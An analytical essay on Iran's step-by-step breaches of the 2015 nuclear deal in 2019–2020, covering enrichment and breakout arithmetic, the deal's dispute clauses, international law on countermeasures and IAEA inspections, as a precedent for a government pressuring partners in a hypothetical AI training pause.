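# Graduated noncompliance as leverage: Iran's nuclear steps of 2019–2020 and a pause on AI training

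## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the question for an AI pause

In graduated noncompliance, a government pressures its partners in an agreement by breaking the agreement's limits in announced, increasingly serious steps while remaining a party to it. Iran did this between July 2019 and January 2020 with the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal it had concluded in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. By then the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions. Iran wanted the remaining parties, especially France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), to make up for the economic relief it had lost.

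Iran's first step was small. The deal allowed it to keep 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. On 1 July 2019 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the limits, verified a stock of 205.0 kg, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). That was 2.2 kg, or about 1%, over the limit. Iran had announced in May that it would stop observing this limit, and its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, confirmed the breach the same day it was verified. The Iran Primer, a chronology from the United States Institute of Peace, recounts that Zarif denied the breach violated the deal and wrote that "we'll reverse" as soon as the E3 met their own obligations. To get back under the limit, Iran would have had to dilute a few kilograms of material.

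### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, a slightly lighter form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a centrifuge, a cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapons typically use about 90%. The same machines can produce both, which is why a civilian enrichment plant worries other governments.

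Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 5%. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren measures this work in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the effort needed to separate the two kinds of uranium. Making 1 kg of 93% uranium takes about 202 SWU from natural uranium, but only 58 from uranium already at 5%. So 71% of the work is done at 5%, and 97% is done at 60%.

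The stockpile matters because each kilogram of bomb material uses up many kilograms of weaker material. Holdren gives the ratio of feed to product as

F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

where xp is the purity of the product, xf that of the feed and xt that of the waste. With feed at 3.67%, the highest purity the deal allowed, and waste at 0.3%, the ratio for a 93% product is about 27.5. An implosion weapon needs roughly 25 kg of such product, hence nearly 690 kg of feed. Iran's 205 kg was less than a third of that. The German broadcaster DW made the same point on the day, in *Iran passes agreed low-enriched uranium limit* (2019): the amount was well below what one weapon requires.

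How fast Iran can enrich uranium depends on the number and type of its centrifuges. Its oldest model, the IR-1, delivers between 0.8 and 1 separative work units (SWU) a year, and its newest machines deliver 6 to 10. The deal left Iran 5,060 IR-1s for enrichment. On Holdren's figures, those would deliver 4,000 to 5,000 SWU a year, and making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from scratch takes about 5,050 SWU, so the job would take a year or slightly more. The same number of the newest machines could finish in between five weeks and two months. An existing stock of enriched uranium shortens all of these times, so a limit on machines would have been much less useful without a limit on the stock.

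Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the purity and size of the state's uranium stock and on its centrifuges. Brookings, the Washington research institute, estimated in January 2020 that the deal had raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about twelve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal's limits would have kept breakout time at a minimum of one year for at least ten years.

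Breakout time was a useful yardstick for negotiators, but it was narrow and a poor forecast of what Iran would do. It covers only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon, not the time needed to turn that material into one. American intelligence estimated in 2015 that the second step would take another year, though Iran could have done both at once. The estimate of breakout time also rests on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the US government thought a secret plant more likely.

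### What each side gave

The main limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) follow from this arithmetic.

| Subject | Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | Enrichment up to 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 machines enriching uranium, all IR-1s, at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
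| Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Heavy water | No accumulation beyond Iran's needs, estimated at 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once the rebuilt Arak reactor was running | 15 years |
| Research | Work with uranium only on four advanced centrifuge types, in small numbers, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |

Heavy water is used in the other route to a bomb, which relies on plutonium. It lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and the reactor's spent fuel contains plutonium that a reprocessing plant can separate for use in a weapon. Iran therefore agreed to rebuild its heavy-water reactor at Arak to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years.

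In return, Iran got relief from many of the sanctions on its economy. The UN Security Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions, though a procedure called snapback could restore them. The European Union lifted its nuclear-related restrictions on banking, insurance, shipping and the import of Iranian oil and gas. The United States stopped applying its nuclear-related sanctions, including those aimed at Iran's oil sales and central bank. American sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles stayed in place, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

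### The American exit and Iran's year of compliance

President Donald Trump ended American participation in the deal on 8 May 2018. In the White House memorandum *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, he ordered officials to restore, within 180 days, every sanction lifted under the deal. His reasons mostly concerned matters outside the nuclear limits, such as Iran's support for armed groups in the region. He also objected that Iran had said it would refuse inspectors access to military sites and that it had twice exceeded the heavy-water limit in 2016. All the sanctions were back in full effect by 5 November 2018, according to a US Treasury statement reproduced by The Iran Primer.

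Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States left the deal. The IAEA's quarterly report of 31 May 2019, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), recorded 174.1 kg of enriched uranium, nothing enriched above 3.67%, no more than 5,060 IR-1s at the main Natanz plant, no enrichment at Fordow and 125.2 tonnes of heavy water. Iran had also installed up to 33 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, which the agency was still discussing with Iran. The American envoy to the agency called this a breach, saying the deal allowed only 30. Even if the envoy was right, the breach was minor compared with the restoration of all American sanctions.

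Brookings judged that Iran greatly valued the international sympathy it had earned by remaining bound by the deal for a year while the United States was not. But that sympathy did not help Iran sell oil. On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the American exit, Iran's Supreme National Security Council (SNSC) gave the remaining parties sixty days to meet their obligations, "especially in banking and oil fields". It promised to resume the commitments it had suspended once they did so, and otherwise to suspend more, step by step. It cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal as its right to act.

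The deal let Iran stay under the stockpile limit by selling surplus enriched uranium abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The US State Department made the limit harder to keep on 3 May, when it threatened sanctions against anyone who took part in such a swap. Iran could still have diluted the surplus at home, which the deal also allowed. Instead, it chose to quadruple its enrichment capacity on 20 May, and it exceeded the limit six weeks later.

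### The question for AI

Developers make an AI model in a training run, in which large numbers of specialised chips process data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its performance. The weights are what the run produces, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The most capable models of the day, known as frontier models, generally come from very large runs, so proposed limits usually apply to training compute.

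A pause agreement would commit governments to stop training AI systems above a set limit until they had met agreed conditions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that the signatories would raise in stages as conditions were met. Raising the cap high enough would amount to ending the agreement. "Pause" is a little too strong a word, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap. In a joint project, which would bind its members more closely, several governments would own and run a single frontier AI programme and could jointly decide to slow or stop its training. Finke treats creating a global project as one possible condition for relaxing a cap, with everyone outside the project still under the original limit.

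Members could disagree about when to end the pause. Finke expects some signatories to believe more strongly than others in the dangers of AI, and their assessments to change faster than in other areas of policy. Two governments might weigh the same evidence differently, one fearing mass unemployment most and the other loss of control over AI systems. A pause can also preserve the ranking its members had when they entered it, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. Salib's argument is about getting China to sign, but a government that had signed could later come to resent being kept in second place. A dissenting member, one that wants the pause to end while its partners do not, might withdraw openly. It might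 instead stay in and resume restricted training a little at a time, telling its partners that it would stop again if they agreed to new terms.

As of December 2026, governments have no pause agreement and no joint project of this kind. Finke describes efforts towards an international agreement as still in very early stages. The slowdown commitments discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) came from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and do not bind any state. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talking about AI safety, with a proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which would not limit training (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Any account of how a dissenting member would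 behave, or how its partners would respond, therefore has to rest on published draft agreements, models and stated reasoning, whereas accounts of Iran's conduct can draw on inspectors' measurements.

The two governments would also be asking for different things. Iran said that its partners were failing to deliver the economic relief they had promised, and it offered to resume its own commitments when they met theirs. A dissenting member's partners might be keeping the agreement exactly as written, and the member would be asking them to give up the limit that the agreement was made to impose. Can a tactic designed to make partners keep their promises also make them lift a limit?

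## The clauses Iran cited for breaching the deal while staying in it

When Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced its first reductions in May 2019, it cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Both contain the words "in whole or in part", which let Iran argue that a government with a grievance could drop one commitment, keep the others and stay in the deal and its Joint Commission, the committee of participants that oversaw it.

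### Paragraphs 26 and 36

In paragraph 26 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the European Union and the United States agreed not to reimpose the sanctions they had lifted. Both commitments were "without prejudice to the dispute resolution process", so a government that wanted sanctions back was supposed to go through that process. At the end of the paragraph, the participants recorded that Iran "has stated that it will treat" renewed sanctions, or new nuclear-related ones, as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal "in whole or in part".

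This wording is awkward for both sides. The other participants recorded what Iran had said it would do without agreeing that it was entitled to do it. But they also did not object or require Iran to follow any procedure first.

In paragraph 36 of the deal, all the participants agreed that any one of them could stop meeting its commitments, in whole or in part, after taking its complaint through several stages.

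| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Senior officials of all participants try to resolve the complaint | 15 days, longer by consensus |
| Foreign ministers | Ministers take it up if any participant asks | 15 days, longer by consensus |
| Advisory Board (optional, alongside or instead of the ministers) | Three members give a non-binding opinion | 15 days |
| Joint Commission again | Officials consider the Board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
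| Complaining participant | It may cease performing, notify the UN Security Council, or both | No limit |
| Security Council | Members vote on continuing the sanctions relief | 30 days |

Without extensions, a government that brought a complaint could stop performing its commitments after 35 days, and the whole procedure would take 65 days. But the participants could extend the talks indefinitely as long as they all agreed (Curtis and Lincy 2020, *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*). After the E3 brought a complaint in January 2020, Josep Borrell, the EU foreign policy chief who coordinated the Joint Commission, reportedly said he would "continuously postpone" the deadline to keep the deal alive.

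No neutral body rules on complaints in this procedure. The Advisory Board would have one independent member, but the negotiators did not say how to choose that person, and the other participants could ignore the Board's opinion. *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, contrasts this with the Iran–US Claims Tribunal of 1981, whose neutral panels could give binding rulings. Under paragraph 36, the complaining government itself judges whether the others have resolved the issue to its satisfaction and whether the issue amounts to "significant non-performance", a term the deal does not define. A complaint therefore has to do little more than go through the stages, which is why Iran and the E3 argued for years about whether Iran had done so.

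### Snapback

A participant with a complaint would trigger snapback by notifying the Security Council. Normally a permanent member of the Council can protect a friendly government by vetoing sanctions against it. Paragraph 37 reversed the veto's effect. The Council would vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief, and if it did not adopt one within 30 days, the old sanctions would return unless the Council decided otherwise. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution. Enough abstentions could also restore them, because the resolution would need nine of fifteen votes, as Wolters Kluwer notes.

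Snapback would restore the provisions of six earlier resolutions, adopted between 2006 and 2010. They would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided the contracts were consistent with the deal. According to Curtis and Lincy, American and European negotiators designed snapback so that Russia and China could not delay the return of sanctions with a long debate.

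Iran was complaining about sanctions, and at this last stage a successful complaint in the Security Council would have brought it more of them. Curtis and Lincy conclude that the negotiators designed the procedure to deal with Iranian violations rather than Iranian grievances. However, paragraph 36 allowed a complaining government to stop performing its commitments "and/or" notify the Council, so Iran could have gone through the earlier stages and reduced its commitments without involving the Council. The risk for Iran was that the E3 might respond with their own complaint and take it to the Council.

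### Iran's letters and the E3's reply

Nobody disputed that US sanctions were back after Trump's order of 6 August 2018. Citing paragraph 26 in a letter to the UN Secretary-General, Iran argued that these were the same sanctions the United States had lifted on 16 January 2016, and that it had reserved the right to respond if they returned.

The argument from paragraph 36 depends on what Iran did in the summer of 2018. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces a letter from Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's foreign minister, to Kaja Kallas, then the EU's foreign policy chief, that gives a chronology. By his account, Iran invoked the dispute procedure in a letter of 10 May 2018, two days after Trump left the deal. The Joint Commission met at the level of political directors on 25 May and of foreign ministers on 6 July. On 21 August Iran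 wrote to Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, that it had already "invoked the dispute resolution mechanism under paragraph 36" and that both meetings were held for that purpose.

Araghchi adds that the E3 did not meaningfully fulfil any of the eleven further commitments they made after the July meeting. He concludes that Iran had exhausted the procedure before it exceeded any limit, and that its later breaches were "remedial measures". Iran's Foreign Ministry made the same argument, under the words "Sequence matters", in an explanatory note in August 2025.

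The E3 rejected all of this in their *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020), issued on 14 January. They wrote that Iran "has never triggered" the dispute procedure and had "no legal grounds to cease implementing" the deal. They regretted the American exit but insisted that they had fully kept their own commitments.

According to Araghchi's reply to Kallas, she counted only two formal uses of the procedure, the E3's in January 2020 and Iran's in July 2020. Iran's complaint is not in doubt, since Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, recorded Borrell's announcement that he had received it. But it concerned the E3's conduct, and Iran had already taken all five of its steps by then. If this was Iran's first complaint under paragraph 36, it came a year too late to justify them.

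### How the two cases fare against the text

The E3's claim that Iran never triggered the procedure looks too strong. Paragraph 36 prescribes no form for a complaint; a participant only has to refer the issue to the Joint Commission. The Commission met exactly 15 days after Iran's letter, and the ministers met six weeks after that. This followed the order set out in the procedure, in which the Advisory Board was optional. Iran's letter to Mogherini also predates its first announced breach by more than eight months, so Iran did not invent its claim afterwards to excuse its steps.

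The evidence is weaker that the other participants understood the meetings the same way. Araghchi quotes the August letter but only describes the one from May. The ministers also took six weeks to meet, well over the 15 days allowed, and Araghchi mentions no agreed extension. The E3 could more safely have argued that Iran never *completed* the procedure.

Curtis and Lincy cautiously side with the E3, writing that the text "appears to support" the view that a government must go through the formal process before it stops meeting its commitments. A Wolters Kluwer post is much firmer, describing Iran's breaches as "remedying a wrong through one's own chosen means". But it concedes that, in fairness, the requirement would count as met if a government had tried in good faith and the other side had stalled. It concludes that Iran had made no such attempt, but does not discuss the letters and meetings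 of 2018.

Neither commentary deals properly with paragraph 26. If Iran's reaction to renewed sanctions needed no procedure, it matters little whether the 2018 meetings counted. Paragraph 36 would still have a purpose under this reading, because it would govern every other kind of complaint. A better objection is that, as the text is worded, the participants recorded Iran's intention without endorsing it. Paragraph 26 still seems the stronger of Iran's two grounds, because it described in advance almost exactly what the United States later did. The E3's statement of January 2020 does not mention paragraph 26.

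Cyrus Safdar made roughly this argument in a comment under the Wolters Kluwer post, writing that the deal specifically allowed Iran's reductions and that Iran had waited a year before making them. However, Safdar cited paragraph 24, which only provides for consultation and then referral to the Joint Commission. Russia and China were also sympathetic. The Russian foreign ministry called Iran's reductions "retaliatory in nature", and both governments criticised the E3 for starting the dispute procedure.

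The two sides also disagreed about whether the E3 had failed Iran. Wolters Kluwer argues that the EU had ended its sanctions as promised and had never committed to making up for American ones. That is mostly right, but it omits paragraph 33, in which the participants promised to "agree on steps to ensure Iran's access" to trade, technology, finance and energy. In November 2018 the EU let SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most international payment messages, disconnect Iranian banks. INSTEX, the channel the E3 set up for trade with Iran, had hardly been used by early 2020. The promise was vague, and the E3 could say they had tried to keep it, but it gave Iran something to complain about besides the conduct of the United States.

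When the E3 notified the Security Council in August 2025, Iran, Russia and China objected that the E3 had not exhausted the dispute procedure in paragraph 36. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, points out that the E3 had once made the same argument against Iran. The E3 had an answer unavailable to Iran, which was that paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, mentions only a notification and a 30-day wait. Iran and its supporters replied that one must read the resolution together with the deal annexed to it, and paragraph 37 of the deal requires a complaining government to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure.

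### Suspension and countermeasures in general international law

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a party may suspend a treaty in whole or in part after another party commits a *material breach*, which means repudiating the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Restoring every American sanction would easily qualify.

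In a treaty with several parties, though, the right is narrower. A government that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty only between itself and the offender. That would have been little use to Iran, because it could not lift the cap on its uranium stock for the United States alone. A government may suspend its obligations towards everyone only when the breach radically changes the position of every party, as when one member of a disarmament treaty rearms. American sanctions radically changed Iran's position, but hardly China's or Germany's. The Convention also bars parties from doing anything during a suspension that would obstruct the treaty from resuming.

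*Countermeasures* fit Iran's conduct better. These are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a government may take in response to another's unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 53 of its Articles on State Responsibility (2001), which are not a treaty but which courts often cite:

- The government must be responding to a prior wrong, and may act only against the state responsible for it, to make that state comply (Article 49).
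- It must leave its own obligations unperformed only for the time being and, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume them (Article 49).
- It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must still follow any dispute procedure in force between the two states (Article 50).
- The response must be commensurate with the injury (Article 51).
- It must first call on the other state to comply, give notice of what it intends and offer to negotiate (Article 52).
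- It must stop as soon as the other state complies (Article 53).

Iran's first steps seem designed to meet the conditions on this list. Iran gave sixty days' notice, stated its demands and promised to resume its commitments if they were met. It then exceeded the stockpile limit by 2.2 kg, which was not out of proportion to the return of all American sanctions. A government that breaks limits gradually and reversibly can claim to be within these rules far more easily than one that abandons every limit at once.

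Two of the conditions were harder for Iran to meet. The United States was the clearest wrongdoer, but Iran was putting pressure on the E3, so it needed to show that the E3 had failed too. Under Article 50, Iran also had to follow the dispute procedure, which raises the dispute over paragraph 36 again. In his letter to Kallas, Araghchi also argued that the E3's complaint of 2020 was an inadmissible "remedy for remedy". The principle is sound, because a lawful countermeasure is not a wrong and so cannot justify another countermeasure in return. But it helps Iran only if Iran's own measures were lawful.

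### A political commitment with a binding resolution attached

All this assumes that the deal was legally binding, and many governments and lawyers think it was not. The participants described their commitments as "voluntary measures". In a 2020 submission to the UN Security Council, the United States called the deal a "political arrangement". Even *Letter from Seyed Abbas Araghchi Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Araghchi, 2025), which accuses the E3 of violating their obligations under the deal, stresses that its members were "Participants" and not "Parties", the usual word in a treaty.

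If the deal was only political, Iran had no treaty to suspend and did not need the law of countermeasures, since breaking a non-binding promise is not unlawful. The E3's statement that Iran had "no legal grounds" would then be irrelevant, because Iran needed none. The United States would also have broken no treaty by leaving. Wolters Kluwer treats the deal as a treaty throughout. Sedehi takes a middle position, arguing that international law requires no particular form for an obligation and that the participants showed an intention to be bound when they promised to implement the deal "in good faith". On that view, the principle of reciprocity applies whatever the document is called.

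UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions. In Resolution 2231, the Council *decided* to end the old sanctions and to bring them back under certain conditions, but it only endorsed the deal itself and urged the participants to implement it in full. The most natural reading is that Iran's nuclear limits remained political commitments, while the penalty for breaking them was legally binding. Under a footnote in the deal, the resolution's provisions also "do not constitute provisions of this JCPOA".

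The resolution also gave governments a reason to stay in the deal. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that paragraph 10 of the resolution still listed it by name as a participant. The E3 governments replied in their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020), issued on 19 September, that the United States had ceased to be a participant when it left in 2018, so its notification could have no legal effect. On that reasoning, a government that leaves the deal loses its powers under it. By staying, Iran kept its seat in the Joint Commission and its right to bring complaints, and could keep demanding the relief it had been promised.

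### The need for someone else's failure

Iran's legal case had many weak points, but Iran could always point to the American sanctions. Each of its possible grounds requires a comparable failing by another party: renewed sanctions under paragraph 26, an unmet commitment under paragraph 36, a material breach under Article 60, or a prior wrong for countermeasures. None of these grounds helps a government whose partners are keeping their commitments, such as a member of a pause agreement that has come to dislike it.

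The law of treaties has one ground for suspension that involves no breach, a *fundamental change of circumstances* (Article 62 of the Vienna Convention), but it is very narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Hungary made this argument at the International Court of Justice in the 1990s to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. It cited, among other things, advances in environmental knowledge since the signing. The Court rejected the argument in 1997, partly because such advances were not completely unforeseen.

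## The five steps of 2019 and 2020, and which could be undone

Between May 2019 and January 2020, Iran announced five steps, about sixty days apart. Each concerned a different limit, and inspectors could measure the results of all but the last.

| Step | Iran's notice | Limit broken | What inspectors first found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 May 2019 | Stockpile of enriched uranium | 205.0 kg of uranium on 1 July, against 202.8 kg allowed |
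| 2 | 7 July 2019 | Purity of 3.67% | Enrichment above 3.67% on 8 July |
| 3 | 5 September 2019 | Research on advanced centrifuges | Extra machines in place or going in on 7 September |
| 4 | 5 November 2019 | No uranium at Fordow | Uranium on site on 6 November, enrichment from 9 November |
| 5 | 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | No change linked to the announcement |

Iran also went over the heavy-water limit in November 2019. It did not count this as a separate step, because it had already renounced that limit in May.

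### The announcement of 8 May 2019

In its May statement, the SNSC dropped the limits on enriched uranium and heavy water. If the sixty days passed without result, Iran would also drop the purity limit and suspend modernisation of the Arak reactor. The SNSC threatened a "strong and immediate response" if anyone referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Crisis Group recorded that President Hassan Rouhani told his cabinet this was "the reduction of our commitments, not withdrawal from it".

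The council did not say how far Iran would raise the purity. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019), Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had spoken of going to 20% at Fordow. Because the council left the figure open, Iran could later stop well below 20% without going back on the council's announcement.

Iran did not carry out the threat over Arak. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, Rouhani said on 3 July that Iran would hold off if the remaining parties kept helping to rebuild the reactor, and those parties had noted good progress a few days earlier. In June 2020 the IAEA reported that Iran had still not gone back to the reactor's original design. Iran may have left Arak alone because its partners were visibly delivering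 something there, unlike on oil and banking.

### July: the stockpile and the purity limit

The first step required no new equipment. Iran enriched uranium faster, kept what it made and waited for the total to pass the limit. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for the atomic energy organisation, had given 27 June as the date for this, according to The Iran Primer. It happened a few days later, and inspectors measured the small excess on 1 July.

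The second step came sixty days after the May announcement. On 7 July Iran gave the IAEA new design information for the main Natanz plant, showing a product enriched to up to 5% uranium-235. Kamalvandi predicted that the agency's measurements would show the breach early the next morning. On 8 July the IAEA used its online monitors to verify that the plant was enriching above 3.67%. The operator put the figure at about 4.5%, and inspectors took samples to check.

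Iran chose to keep enrichment at 4.5%, though it could have gone much higher. Before the deal it had made about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, a level that takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). In September 2019 Iran said it could resume 20% enrichment within one or two days.

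Iran had no practical use for uranium enriched to either level. Ali Akbar Velayati, an adviser to the Supreme Leader, said that Iran needed uranium enriched to 5% for its power station at Bushehr, but the Arms Control Association pointed out that Russia already supplied the station's fuel. The deal also allowed Iran to import 20% fuel for its research reactor. Iran enriched further mainly to put pressure on the other parties.

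Enriching to the higher level changed the stockpile slowly. By 19 August Iran had 241.6 kg of enriched uranium, but 216.5 kg of that was still at 3.67%, according to the Associated Press report *UN Atomic Watchdog* (Metzler, 2019). Six weeks of enrichment to the higher level had produced only about 25 kg.

### September: research on advanced centrifuges

Rouhani announced the third step in early September, saying all of Iran's research commitments under the deal would be "completely removed by Friday", 6 September, when the second sixty-day period ended. The IAEA dates the speech to 5 September and The Iran Primer to 4 September.

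In the tests that the deal allowed, operators measure how well advanced centrifuges separate uranium gas into an enriched part and waste. Then they mix the two back together, so they learn about the machine without building up a stock of enriched uranium. Iran changed the pipes at its pilot plant at Natanz to collect the two separately, which turned a test line into a small production line.

On 7 September the IAEA found 22 IR-4 centrifuges, one IR-5, 30 IR-6 and three of a smaller variant, the IR-6s, installed or being installed. Iran announced the same day that it had begun enriching with some of these centrifuges, but inspectors found none of them running on uranium that day or the next. The IAEA reported that by 25 September every cascade already installed on two of the research lines was accumulating enriched uranium or ready to do so. Iran was also preparing much larger cascades, with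 164 machines each, for the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6.

The word "research" understates this step. FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), published by a Washington institute critical of the deal, put Iran's enrichment capacity in November at 6,190 SWU a year, up from 4,554. The new IR-2m cascade added about 607 SWU, the IR-4 cascade 540 and the first 30 IR-6s on their new line 183. Fordow, where Iran had just begun enriching with about 340 old IR-1s, would have added only about 306 at the 0.9 SWU per machine that FDD assumed. On these figures, the research step accounted for about four-fifths of the increase.

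However, much of this capacity did not immediately produce useful material. The two lines with a mixture of smaller cascades enriched uranium only to 2% or less. They had accumulated 30.5 kg of this material by early November and 268.5 kg by 19 February 2020, so the total stockpile from then on somewhat overstates how close Iran was to a bomb.

### November: Fordow and heavy water

Iran began the fourth step with inspectors present. It wrote to the IAEA on 5 November asking for them to be at Fordow the next day. On 6 November the IAEA verified that Iran had moved a cylinder of natural uranium gas from Natanz to Fordow and connected it to two cascades, to prepare the machines for enrichment.

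Enrichment started on 9 November in those two cascades, which had been spinning empty since January 2016. Iran added two idle cascades on 25 November. On 22 January 2020 it added the last two, which the deal had set aside for making stable isotopes. The IAEA reported that all 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges that the deal allowed at Fordow for purposes other than enrichment were then enriching uranium.

Fordow alarmed other governments more than its output would suggest. Iran had built it secretly and underground, and it would be difficult or impossible to destroy completely in a military strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves*. Albright and Burkhard write in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that documents from the Iranian nuclear archive that Israel seized indicate the site was originally designed to make weapons-grade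 uranium. Even so, Iran used only its oldest centrifuges there and enriched uranium to 4.5%, rather than the 20% that Salehi had mentioned in May.

Iran told the IAEA on 16 November that it had passed the heavy-water limit of 130 tonnes, and the IAEA measured 131.5 tonnes the next day. This was about 1% over the limit, much like the first uranium breach. The stock hardly grew afterwards, measuring 132.7 tonnes in February 2020 and 132.6 in May. Iran kept producing heavy water, but it shipped some abroad and used some in medical research.

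The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Deal Breach* concluded that the excess posed no proliferation risk because the Arak reactor was still unfinished.

### January 2020: the last step

On 5 January 2020 Iran abandoned the limit on the number of centrifuges, which it called "the last key point of the operational restrictions". According to Crisis Group, Iran's statement added that no operational restrictions still applied, including those on capacity, purity, stockpile and research. The date of the announcement had been predictable for two months. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani two days earlier, but the Arms Control Association describes the announcement as expected and not a response to his death.

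The fifth announcement was the broadest and had the least visible effect. Iran did not say how many centrifuges it would install, only that "technical needs" would now guide the programme. In March 2020 the IAEA had seen no change in Iran's nuclear activities connected with the announcement, and the main Natanz plant still had no more than 5,060 IR-1s. The IAEA found the same in June.

The programme was still growing in other ways. Besides starting the last two cascades at Fordow, Iran enlarged its new IR-6 cascade from 30 machines in November to 72 in February and 135 in June. The agency also counted 1,057 IR-1s at Fordow, 13 over the deal's limit for the site, but those 13 were for isotope research and most had been there before the January announcement. All this continued work Iran had begun under the third and fourth steps.

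Iran also ended the sixty-day cycle. Analysts writing in December 2019 for War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, had counted six more occasions for a new step before the American election in November 2020. But on 5 January 2020 Foreign Minister Javad Zarif called this step the "final" one, and Iran set no new deadline. Iran had now broken every major limit, so to add pressure it would have had to go further past the same limits or start cutting back inspections.

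### What inspectors could still see

Iran left inspections largely in place throughout. In March 2020 the IAEA still had daily access to Natanz and Fordow on request, and its online monitors and electronic seals were working. Iran also kept applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than the standard rules. When the pandemic disrupted travel that spring, the IAEA chartered aircraft to get its inspectors in and out, and credited the "exceptional cooperation" of Austria and Iran.

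Inspections made the steps believable, because other governments could verify that Iran had broken a limit and that it had gone no further. If Iran had expelled the inspectors and then claimed to be enriching to 4.5%, its partners would have had to allow for the possibility that the real figure was 20% or more. With monitoring in place, the agency would have detected a move to higher purity quickly, as the Arms Control Association noted.

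Inspectors did not have complete access, though. In September the IAEA found Iran making centrifuge rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under the agency's surveillance, although inspectors were still monitoring the manufacture of the tubes. FDD inferred that Iran either had hidden stocks of carbon fibre or had acquired some without registering it. FDD also criticised the agency's November report for not discussing an occasion when Iran denied an inspector access at Natanz.

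Inspectors had also found particles of processed natural uranium at a site that Iran had never declared. The agency pressed Iran for an explanation but did not get one that settled the matter. This was separate from the five steps, but it limits what one can conclude from them. The measurements at Natanz and Fordow were good evidence of what Iran was doing at those sites, but they could not rule out a secret plant elsewhere.

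### How the steps shortened breakout time

The first two steps initially made little difference to breakout time. The Arms Control Association still put it at about twelve months in July 2019. In September, The Iran Primer judged that the breaches were too small to change it significantly, because Iran would have needed about four times its existing stock of uranium for one bomb and would then have had to enrich it to weapons grade. The estimates fell faster after that.

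| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016, with the deal in force | 12 months | US government |
| January 2016, with the deal in force | 12.4 months, or 7 to 8 if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2ms | Albright and Burkhard |
| November 2019 | 6 to 10 months, down from 8 to 12 | FDD |
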